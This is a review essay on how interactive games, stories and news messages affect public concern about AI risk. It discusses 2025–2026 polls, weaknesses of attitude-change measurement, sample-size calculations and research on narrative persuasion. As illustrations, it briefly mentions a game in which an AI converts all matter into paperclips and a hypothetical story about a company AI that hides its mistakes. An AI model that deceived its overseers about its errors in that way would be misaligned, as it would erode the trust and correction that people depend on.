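# Effects of Short Interactive Games and Narratives on Public Attitudes Toward AI Risk

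## What these interventions are, and what the public already believes about AI risk

Campaigners, researchers and game designers make short games, stories and conversations to change what people think about the dangers of artificial intelligence. AI risk, in the broad sense, is any harm people expect from AI, including biased decisions, lost jobs and human extinction. Existential risk is the narrower danger that AI causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity. The question is whether ten minutes of play or reading can change what someone thinks about AI, and whether the change lasts.

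### What the participant does

The interventions differ most in how much the participant does. In the simplest, people read headlines or a short argument, such as the one-sentence statement of May 2023 in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In others, people read a story, such as a few pages about a company that loses control of its AI system. Readers who are absorbed in the plot (narrative transportation) may argue less with its message. In an interactive story, the reader also makes choices that change the plot, such as whether, as head of a laboratory, to release a system that has failed a safety test.

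A persuasive game, one built to change what players think about a subject outside the game, can also make its point through its rules. In *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that Frank Lantz released in 2017, the player is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. A player who does well eventually turns all the matter in the universe into paperclips, so the game can show why a harmless-sounding goal might be dangerous without having a character explain it.

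Prebunking games instead aim to give people practice in spotting manipulation before they encounter it in real life. In *Bad News*, players run a fake-news operation and use its tricks. These games succeed if players get better at judging messages, regardless of how their opinion of AI changes.

Real products mix these types. A game about AI usually contains a lot of text, so its effect may come from reading that text rather than from playing.

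### What a campaign may want to change

"Changing minds about AI" can mean several things. A campaign may aim to raise awareness that some experts fear a catastrophe. It may aim to increase people's estimate of its probability, which is a belief, or to make them worry more, which is a feeling. It may seek support for a policy, which is an attitude (an evaluation of something as good or bad). Or it may seek action, such as a letter to a legislator or a changed vote.

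Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of surveys for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) distinguish between what people think about AI, what they feel about it, and how they act. They found that the vast majority of survey questions on AI address only what people think.

Awareness of AI is a poor guide to knowledge of it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026 and found that 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, about what random guessing would give.

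The gap between believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction and treating it as a political priority is even wider. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026 for the magazine *The Argument*. About 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of voters named AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not name it. A game could therefore convince many more people that extinction is likely without leading more of them to rank AI as a top issue.

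### How an experiment isolates an effect

Surveying a game's players reveals little about the game's effect, because people who choose to play a game about AI risk are probably already interested in AI risk. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to play the game and others to a control group that does not, so that the two groups are alike on average in age, politics, earlier worry about AI and everything else. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the game is the likely cause. The control group also helps separate the game's effect from that of the news, because both groups hear any alarming story that breaks during the study.

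The psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 402 Americans to two groups (as described in Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). One group talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes and then took a survey about AI, while the other went straight to the survey. A difference between the groups could come from the chatbot or merely from spending ten minutes on something. Many researchers therefore prefer an active control, a group that does a similar but irrelevant task.

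Studies use different scales, so researchers convert results to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average, and the effect is

effect in SD = (average of players − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation of the answers.

Suppose people rate their worry from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation (SD) of 2.5 points. If players average 6.5 and the control group averages 6.0, the effect is 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.2 SD, which researchers usually call small. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average player is more worried than 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect of that size is too small to notice in any one person, but it could matter across an electorate if it lasted.

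### Public opinion in autumn 2026

New games and stories about AI risk reach a public that is already worried. Much of the polling comes from September 2026, an unusual month for AI news. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher had just left the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of gambling with people's lives, and that Anthropic's chief executive had called on the leading companies to slow down together.

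Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, covers US adults nationally. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The polling company YouGov asked a similar question in Britain in December 2025. The table lists these polls' questions alongside the one from *The Argument*.

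| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, US | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
| Politico, September 2026, US (The Express Tribune; Landymore) | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
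| *The Argument*, May–June 2026, US voters (Jain) | How likely is humanity to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| YouGov, December 2025, Britain | Are you concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity? | 75% concerned |

Americans fear other harms from AI more than extinction. In the 2026 edition of Chapman University's annual ranking of the nation's fears, based on data from the spring, AI entered the top ten for the first time. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, while corrupt government officials remained first. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it. A game about a machine that escapes control therefore addresses the less common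 of these two concerns.

The September news does not explain all of this. Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier edition released on 30 March. It found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The September figure was 53%. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

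Answers about AI policy depend heavily on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was good enough and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety; 47% preferred to slow down. Many who accept a pause when the alternative is full speed probably want something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans favoured slowing AI but opposed stopping it.

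### Why one study found optimism

A very different result circulated in March 2026, when Hedrih wrote in an article on the Guingrich and Graziano study that most Americans do not fear an AI apocalypse. The study is titled *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, where "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and they leaned somewhat towards agreeing with favourable statements about AI.

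Wording explains part of the gap. To agree with that statement, a person must already be worried about one definite outcome. Quinnipiac's question is much easier to agree with. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, yet deny worrying that AI will take over the world. YouGov used even stricter wording in Britain on 10 September 2026, when it asked whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Those options don't let respondents express mild concern about a remote possibility.

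Polls from 2023 support this reading, because the public mood was the same for all of them. Guingrich and Graziano collected their answers in June 2023. Around the same time, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. A 2023 Quinnipiac poll, reported in The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, asked whether AI would threaten or help humanity, and 54% chose threaten while 31% chose help.

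In early 2026, YouGov asked Americans about "a technology" ending the human race and found 41% concerned. Because AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI alone. But it was lower than the AI figure from 2023, even though worry about AI had grown in between. Naming AI in the question seems to bring the danger to mind.

Far fewer people name AI as a risk when they aren't prompted. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), about 1,500 British adults listed the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Only 9% mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change.

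Wording does not fully explain the optimistic study's results. The study was reported in the news in 2026, but its data come from June 2023. Its participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and some had just spent ten minutes with a chatbot. In April 2026, King's College London (2026) gave 2,000 people in the UK agree-or-disagree statements, and 41% said they were afraid of AI while 24% thought it positive for humanity. That survey covered a different country, but the agree-or-disagree format evidently does not produce optimism by itself. The optimistic study is best read as a record of how one online sample felt in 2023.

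### How much room is left

High existing concern about AI risk makes it harder both to raise concern further and to measure any increase. Someone who chose the top answer, "very concerned", before playing a game cannot choose a higher one afterward, even if the game affected them strongly. When most people start near the top of a scale, the scale can show little increase, which is known as a ceiling effect.

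The largest effect an intervention could have depends on the question. Scoring Quinnipiac's four answers on human survival from 1 to 4 gives an average of about 3.0 and a standard deviation of about 1.0. If every respondent moved to "very concerned", the effect would be about 1 SD, so there is room for a small or even a medium effect. An effect of 0.2 SD would require roughly a third of the people below the top answer to move up one step. The same poll asked how important it is for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% said "very important". The largest possible effect on that question is about 0.5 SD, and an effect of 0.2 SD would require about three-fifths of those below the top answer to move up one step.

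A null result in 2026 may therefore mean that the game failed or that concern was already too high for the question to register an increase. The 73% headline figure combines "somewhat" and "very" concerned, so it would not change if a game moved people from the first to the second.

Concern has more room to grow in some groups than national averages suggest. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern at 61% among American liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and at 44% among conservatives, barely changed from 45%. A campaign could still raise worry among conservatives, though three years of news have not done so. Among other groups, there is more room to change other outcomes, such as how high voters rank AI among their priorities or how well people understand the danger.

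The rise in concern also makes older experiments a less reliable guide to how people would respond today. A message that raised concern in 2023 or 2024 reached people who were less concerned to begin with and who may have been hearing the argument for the first time.

Three kinds of evidence could show whether games and stories can shift attitudes further. Experiments on AI-risk messages measure the relevant opinions, but few of the messages are interactive. Experiments on games and interactive stories test interaction directly, but on subjects other than AI. The third kind would come from games about AI risk, but hardly anyone has measured their effects. For now, any claim that such a game works has to depend on the first two kinds of research, and on the assumption that findings about AI articles or games on other subjects also apply to games about AI.

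## How a change in attitude to AI risk is measured

The easiest way to measure a change in attitude is to ask people whether they have changed their minds. The most demanding is to randomly assign them to a message or a comparable activity, then question them all again weeks later. Many of the most encouraging results about AI-risk messages come from the easier methods.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

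Around the start of 2025, Noah Wilson ran a pilot study in which 100 people in the United States each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts about catastrophic risks from AI. Twenty were Wilson's friends and family, and 80 came from the paid survey site Prolific. One text summarised expert opinion, and another explained how an AI might cause harm by pursuing its goals too literally. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company. The last was a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

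Those percentages do not measure how much concern rose. Every participant read something, so Wilson could not compare readers with non-readers. The question is also unreliable, because someone who was already very worried may choose "more concerned" as the nearest available way to say "I am worried". Psychologists call this response substitution, where people answer the question they would like to answer instead of the one they were asked.

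Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, used randomised experiments to check questions that ask people how their own attitudes changed. In one test, participants read a profile of Tony Cornish, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, which said a colleague had accused him of sexual harassment. Asked whether the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish, 87% of Democrats said it did, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Other participants read the profile either with or without the accusation and rated their support on a seven-point scale. The accusation lowered Republicans' support by two points but had almost no effect on Democrats, who presumably would not have voted for Cornish anyway. In 12 of 20 such comparisons, people's reports of their own change were in the wrong direction.

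People often don't notice that their answers have changed. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) asked participants the same policy question twice in one survey. Among those who gave a different answer the second time, half said their opinion had stayed about the same, and 11% said it had moved in the direction opposite to the actual change. Some of those shifts were probably random wavering that nobody would notice.

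A better method is to ask people for their opinion now, and then ask what they would have answered if they had not known the new information. In Graham and Coppock's tests, this method got the direction of the change wrong in only 3 of the 20 comparisons. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compared both methods on concern about COVID after a new variant appeared. With the direct question, 39% of respondents counted as "more concerned", compared with 17% with the two-part method. Wilson's 79% may be inflated in the same way, though nobody can say by how much.

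Wilson assigned the four texts at random, so their results can fairly be compared with each other. The loss-of-control story scored highest and the explanation of literal goals lowest, but differences that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Wilson also reported a "moderate" effect on concern, using Cohen's f. Here that statistic measures how much the four texts' results differed from one another, so it doesn't show that reading any of them raised concern.

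### Asking before and after

Researchers can ask the same question before and after the message to avoid relying on people's memory of their earlier opinions. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that advocates reducing threats to humanity's survival, did this with 500 American and Dutch participants in a study published in 2023. Each of ten groups of 50 read one article or watched one video about AI, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023 the organisation repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven media items. Average estimates rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

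The answers clearly changed, and too little time had passed for outside news to be the cause. But participants had just seen an argument for a high number, and some may have given one out of politeness or because they took it to be the right answer. Others may have changed their estimate simply because they were thinking about an unfamiliar question for a second time. Without a control group, these influences can't be separated from the effect of the argument itself.

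The Observatory's other measure was weaker. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction, and the Observatory counted a person as more aware if AI entered the list or moved up it. By that count, 40% of the 500 participants became more aware. But the Observatory recorded a move down the list as "no effect", so the result could not be negative. Even if the lists had changed at random, with AI moving down as often as up, the measure would still have shown an increase in awareness. The average rise of 6.8 points does not have this flaw, because any decreases would have lowered it.

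When weeks or months separate the two questions, news in the meantime can seriously distort the measured change. Before seeing any article or video, 6.9% of participants named AI as a likely cause of extinction in December 2022, and 12.3% did in April 2023, by which time most of them had heard of ChatGPT. A campaign that had surveyed the public on those two dates could have wrongly attributed the rise to its own work. This comparison is imperfect because the earlier group included Dutch participants and the later one did not.

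The most recent before-and-after study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed the audience before and after an event on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the survey report, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

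The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. Participants chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range, so the median jumped 20 points when it crossed from the 40–60% range into the 60–80% range. Of the 89 participants, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Participants were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates both times.

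The audience was also unusual, because people had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate beforehand was three times that of AI researchers in a 2023 survey. Of the 129 who answered the first survey, 40 could not be matched to a second one, and people who left early because the talk bored or annoyed them would be among those missing. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, although the survey was anonymous.

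How the change varied with people's knowledge of the subject is more informative than the headline result. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 moved up and none moved down. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, none moved up and 2 moved down. This pattern would be expected if the event taught newcomers an argument that experts already knew, but also if newcomers were more willing to go along with the speaker because they had no settled view.

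### Random assignment and the choice of control group

A control group supplies the missing comparison. If researchers question both groups before and after, then

effect = (change among players) − (change in the control group).

Suppose the Observatory had randomly assigned half its participants to answer twice without reading or watching anything, and their average estimate had risen by 4 points. Only 2.8 points of the 6.8-point rise could then have come from the articles and videos.

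A control group that does nothing, as in Guingrich and Graziano's chatbot study, is a passive control. This is the right comparison for a campaigner deciding whether a game is better than no game. But a researcher who wants to know why a game works needs an active control, in which the control group does a different activity, and the choice of that activity determines what the experiment can show.

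| What the control group does | What could explain a difference from players of an AI-risk game |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The message, the reminder of AI, the playing or the time spent |
| Plays an unrelated game | The message or the reminder of AI |
| Plays a similar game about harmless uses of AI | The message about risk |
| Reads an article with the same argument | Playing instead of reading |

A game about AI risk can change attitudes more than an unrelated puzzle game does, but no more than an article does. To interpret a report that "the game had an effect", a reader needs to know what the comparison group did.

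### A poll with a sham argument

Katja Grace and Nathan Young tried something close to an active control in a poll for the research group AI Impacts, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024). They surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and gave their estimate again.

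Ten of the arguments came from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024). The eleventh was a sham that was introduced, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Because it gave readers no reason to fear extinction, any rise among them would need another cause.

In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. The sham argument ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top on the "compelling" rating, where all eleven arguments averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5.

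The high rating for the sham argument may be more reasonable than it looks. A reader of the post's copy on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the text is a good argument that AI will matter to music, and people may have rated it on that basis. Ratings are still a poor guide to persuasion. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it. Its text cited expert estimates of the chance of extinction, such as 5%. Participants' average starting estimate was 24%, so many may have taken the experts' figure as a reason to lower their own. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control did best, ahead of arguments about AI as a new and competing kind of agent. However, AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and if the main round split its participants evenly,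 only about 45 people read each argument, which is too few to trust the ranking.

The way people entered their answer also affected their estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Button users gave lower estimates from the start. Young suspected that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A study that counts how many people "changed their minds" would therefore find more with a slider, whatever the message.

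Counterarguments had the most striking effect. In the first round, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Grace and Young removed the objections in later rounds, and estimates then rose on average. They did not randomly assign people to see the objections, so the evidence comes from comparing small rounds. But a split of 21 to 7 would rarely occur by chance, and it suggests that the small average rise in the main round depended on people hearing only one side.

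### When participants guess the purpose

A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher hopes to find. Games about AI risk seem especially prone to it, because someone who has just played a game in which a machine destroys the world can guess why the next question is about AI. Giving the control group an unrelated game does not solve this, because that game doesn't hint at the study's purpose. AI Impacts' sham argument was a better control in this respect, since its readers also expected an argument about a threat to humanity.

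Economists have measured demand effects by trying to cause them. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, 2018) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately signalled the answer they wanted, to estimate the most that weaker, accidental signals could change answers. Across 11 standard tasks, these limits averaged 0.13 SD. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) reports that revealing the purpose of five repeated survey experiments, with more than 12,000 participants, did not change the results. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) reports that strongly pushing participants towards false conclusions did not erase or reverse any of the four effects tested. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review of this research, concludes that demand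 effects probably have limited influence and that good design normally deals with them.

In a study of AI risk, a bias of 0.13 SD matters little beside a large effect, but it could account for most of an apparent effect of 0.2 SD. The political scientist Gaurav Sood offers another explanation for the null results in *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), which is that people who barely read a survey cannot guess its purpose. If he is right, an absorbing game could produce larger demand effects than the dull surveys researchers have tested, because its players are paying attention.

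Researchers can make the study's purpose harder to guess by mixing the AI questions with questions on other subjects, or by asking them later in a survey that does not mention the game. They can also record what people do, such as signing a petition or donating money, because acting takes more commitment than giving a polite answer.

Jordan and colleagues tested how asking people the same question before and after affects the results. In six political experiments with 13,163 US adults, they randomly varied whether participants answered the key question beforehand. Asking beforehand made the measured effects about 20% smaller on average, probably in part because some people remember their first answer and want to be consistent. So in a randomised experiment, asking a question twice is more likely to hide part of an effect than to create one by drawing attention to the subject.

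### Who answers and who drops out

Random assignment makes the two groups similar to each other but not to the public. A commenter on the Observatory's first study noted that Prolific's users were unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. By 2026 American liberals were much more worried about AI than conservatives were, so a game would have less room to raise concern in a mostly liberal sample. Researchers can give more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, but the participants are still habitual survey-takers. Jordan and colleagues found that the typical Prolific participant had taken at least 30 surveys in the past month, compared with two for the typical participant on AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits its members by random sampling.

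The same message can also have different effects on different panels. When Jordan and colleagues told people that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the US federal budget, support for aid rose by 0.11 on a 0-to-1 scale among Prolific users, 0.09 on AmeriSpeak and 0.06 on Lucid, another online panel. Lucid's participants failed about six times as many attention checks as Prolific's, so the effect may have been smaller there because fewer people read the message.

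Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, can be a more serious problem than an unusual sample, because it can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable. Suppose 100 people play a game about AI risk, 100 do something else, and both groups start with an average worry of 6.0 out of 10. The game has no effect, but 30 players find the subject silly and quit, and their average worry is 4.6. The remaining 70 players then average 6.6, while the other group still averages 6.0. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the game appears to have raised worry by 0.24 standard deviations.

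Researchers can best guard against bias from dropout by questioning everyone they assigned to the game, including those who quit, and comparing the groups as assigned. That estimate includes people who played for only a minute, so it is usually smaller than the effect on those who finish. It is also closer to what a campaign would achieve, because many people who open a free game online leave early. When quitters refuse to answer, researchers should at least report how many left each group.

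The strongest design combines random assignment and an active control with a further survey days or weeks later. Its main drawback is attrition. The later survey shows whether a change outlasts the mood the game created, and it makes demand effects less likely because participants may no longer connect the questions with the game. Both groups must answer again, because news may have changed everyone's attitudes in the meantime. The Observatory did not measure how long effects lasted in either of its studies. It cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist, but a follow-up would still be needed to show whether the effects it found do.

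### Many outcomes and one lucky result

A survey can easily include ten questions about AI, and each one makes a false positive more likely. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If a game has no effect on ten independent outcomes, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 outcomes, it is about 64%.

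Comparing subgroups also multiplies the number of tests. The Observatory's first study had two main outcomes and looked for differences by age, gender, education, country and field of work, which allows ten comparisons. It reported that people with a bachelor's degree responded more strongly than others, a result significant at the 5% level. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.5% for ten, so the finding about degrees may be due to chance. The evidence that women responded more strongly than men was better, but it was reported only as below 1%, which leaves unclear whether it would meet the 0.5% threshold.

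A study also needs to measure the outcomes it makes claims about. A message may persuade people that AI could cause a catastrophe without changing how likely or how bad they think it would be. A prebunking game may make players call every message false without making them better at spotting the false ones. Researchers who measure all of these outcomes can be tempted to present whichever one changed as their main outcome.

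Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses, main outcomes and planned analysis before they collect data. Jordan and colleagues preregistered the prediction that asking a question twice would not bias an experiment's results, and then reported that it did. They also replaced one planned analysis with a simpler one and said so in a note, which let readers judge the change. Preregistration does not correct weaknesses in a study's design, such as the lack of a control group in a before-and-after study.

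### How many participants an experiment needs

Small effects require large experiments, because chance alone makes two groups differ. With n people in each group, the typical chance difference between their averages (the standard error) is √(2/n) standard deviations. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Researchers usually also want 80% power, meaning an 80% probability of detecting the effect if it is real. For that, the true effect d, measured in SD, must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

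d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d².

Detecting an effect half as large therefore requires four times as many participants. If 40% of participants will drop out before the final survey, researchers must also recruit two-thirds more people, because the required number has to be divided by 0.6.

| True effect | People per group who must finish | People per group to recruit if 40% drop out | Total to recruit for two groups |
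|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | about 390 | about 650 | about 1,300 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | about 2,620 | about 5,230 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | about 10,470 | about 20,930 |

Recruiting this many people restores the study's power but does not reduce the bias that arises when different kinds of people drop out of each group.

By this standard, the early AI-risk studies were far too small to compare one message with another. Wilson had 25 readers per text, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 SD or more between two texts. AI Impacts had roughly 45 readers per argument, which lowers that threshold to about 0.6 SD. In the Observatory's second study, which had 50 people in each group, awareness rose among 52% of those who saw an item from *The Economist* and 48% of those who saw one from CNN, a difference of two people.

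Wilson's 80 Prolific participants cost $125.71, or about $1.57 each. At that price, an experiment to detect an effect of 0.2 SD with 40% dropout would cost about $2,100, and one to detect an effect of 0.05 SD would cost about $33,000. These estimates are low because a ten-minute game takes longer than a three-minute text and participants also expect payment for the follow-up.

Asking the main question beforehand reduces the number of participants an experiment needs. Each person's first answer predicts much of the second, so researchers can remove that part of the variation from the comparison. In the three experiments where Jordan and colleagues compared separate groups, as a study of a game would, this cut the standard error by 31% to 48%. Even if the measured effect also shrinks by 20%, the experiment needs only about two-fifths to three-quarters as many participants.

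Asking the attitude question beforehand as well as afterward reduces the number of participants needed, which matters most when testing whether interaction itself persuades people. If a game shifts attitudes by 0.2 SD and an article with the same argument shifts them by 0.15 SD, a study needs about 390 people per group to show that the game has a larger effect than an unrelated activity, but 6,280 per group to show that it has a larger effect than the article. Asking the question beforehand reduces the second number to roughly 2,700 to 4,700.

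## How stories and news reports change concern about AI

Most experiments on AI-risk messages give people something to read, such as a story, a news report or a few headlines. Their results show how much a message can change attitudes without choices or rules, which is the baseline a game has to beat. Stories are the most relevant format because many games tell them and psychologists have a detailed theory of why they persuade.

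### From absorption to belief

A story might follow an engineer who discovers that her company's AI system hides its mistakes, and whose manager releases it anyway. A reader caught up in the plot gives it nearly all their attention, so they don't stop to object that a real company would have caught the problem. They start to see events from the engineer's side and want what she wants, which psychologists call identification. They also picture the office and the manager's face, so the events feel a little like something they witnessed. Afterwards they may find it easier to believe that AI companies release unsafe systems, even if no character says so.

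Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, called a reader's absorption in a story "transportation". They took the idea from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared reading to travelling and coming home somewhat changed. In their account, a person weighing an argument checks it against what they already know, while an absorbed reader temporarily loses touch with some of that knowledge.

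In one experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. The students then rated their absorption, for example by saying whether their minds had wandered. The more absorbed half thought such violence was more likely and were more inclined to restrict psychiatric patients' freedom. Both differences were about 0.4 SD and of borderline statistical significance. Some students read the story labelled as journalism and others as fiction, but the label made almost no difference to their absorption or beliefs.

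People who are easily absorbed may differ from others in many ways, so this comparison does not show that absorption changed anyone's mind. Green and Brock therefore asked 50 students about their beliefs weeks before the students read the story, and found that those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment with 258 people, they told some readers to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. Those readers were less absorbed and agreed less with the story's implications. This is better evidence that absorption changes minds, though people looking for difficult words may also take in less of the story.

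In their review *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) find uneven evidence for the other steps. Several experiments link identification to attitude change, but few have tested mental imagery directly. A meta-analysis found that stories provoke less resistance than other messages, even when their persuasive purpose is obvious. Researchers have reduced absorption with distracting tasks but have not managed to increase it by telling people to immerse themselves. Readers are also less absorbed in stories they find corny, which is a risk for campaigns that try too hard to move them.

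A story set in the future can still absorb people, because plausibility seems to matter more than factual truth. Readers also generalise from single cases. Green and Appel describe an experiment in which a story about a student dropping out of school influenced participants' beliefs about the causes of dropping out, even though researchers had warned them that the story was untypical. A story about one reckless AI laboratory could likewise change what people think of AI laboratories in general, even if that laboratory is untypical.

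Although people argue back less against a story, other experiments in the review suggest that they also process its arguments less thoroughly, which helps a weak argument but may make a strong one less persuasive. A campaigner who thinks the case for existential risk is strong might do better to state it plainly, without a story.

### How large the effect of a story usually is

Meta-analyses of persuasive stories usually report a correlation, r, between exposure to the story and agreement with it. If the groups being compared are equal in size, this converts to standard deviations as

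effect in SD = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²).

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined studies on many topics. Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, looked only at health and found a much smaller effect.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Participants | r | Approximate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
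| Braddock and Dillard | Beliefs | 7,376 | 0.17 | 0.35 SD |
| Braddock and Dillard | Attitudes | 7,132 | 0.19 | 0.39 SD |
| Shen and colleagues | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour on health | 9,330 | 0.063 | 0.13 SD |

In the health studies, audio and video stories had significant effects but printed ones did not. Published averages like these are probably too high, because researchers and journals are more willing to publish experiments that found an effect.

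The advantage of a story over a factual text is smaller and less certain. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. They suggest that beliefs and attitudes depend more on reasoning and intentions more on feeling. A review of vaccination messages summarised by Green and Appel found that stories did better than statistics only about half the time, usually by a very small margin. If the same holds for AI, a campaign would gain more by getting people to read anything at all than by turning its article into a story.

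### Headlines about existential risk

Critics of existential-risk campaigns argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

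Each experiment had four groups. Three read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about existential risks from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the three reading groups.

The existential-risk headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is typical for such a scale, both effects were slightly above 0.2 SD. In June, Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. That is about 3% of the scale's range, compared with about 6% for the June result on the five-point scale. The ten-point result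 was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests, which was necessary because the researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses.

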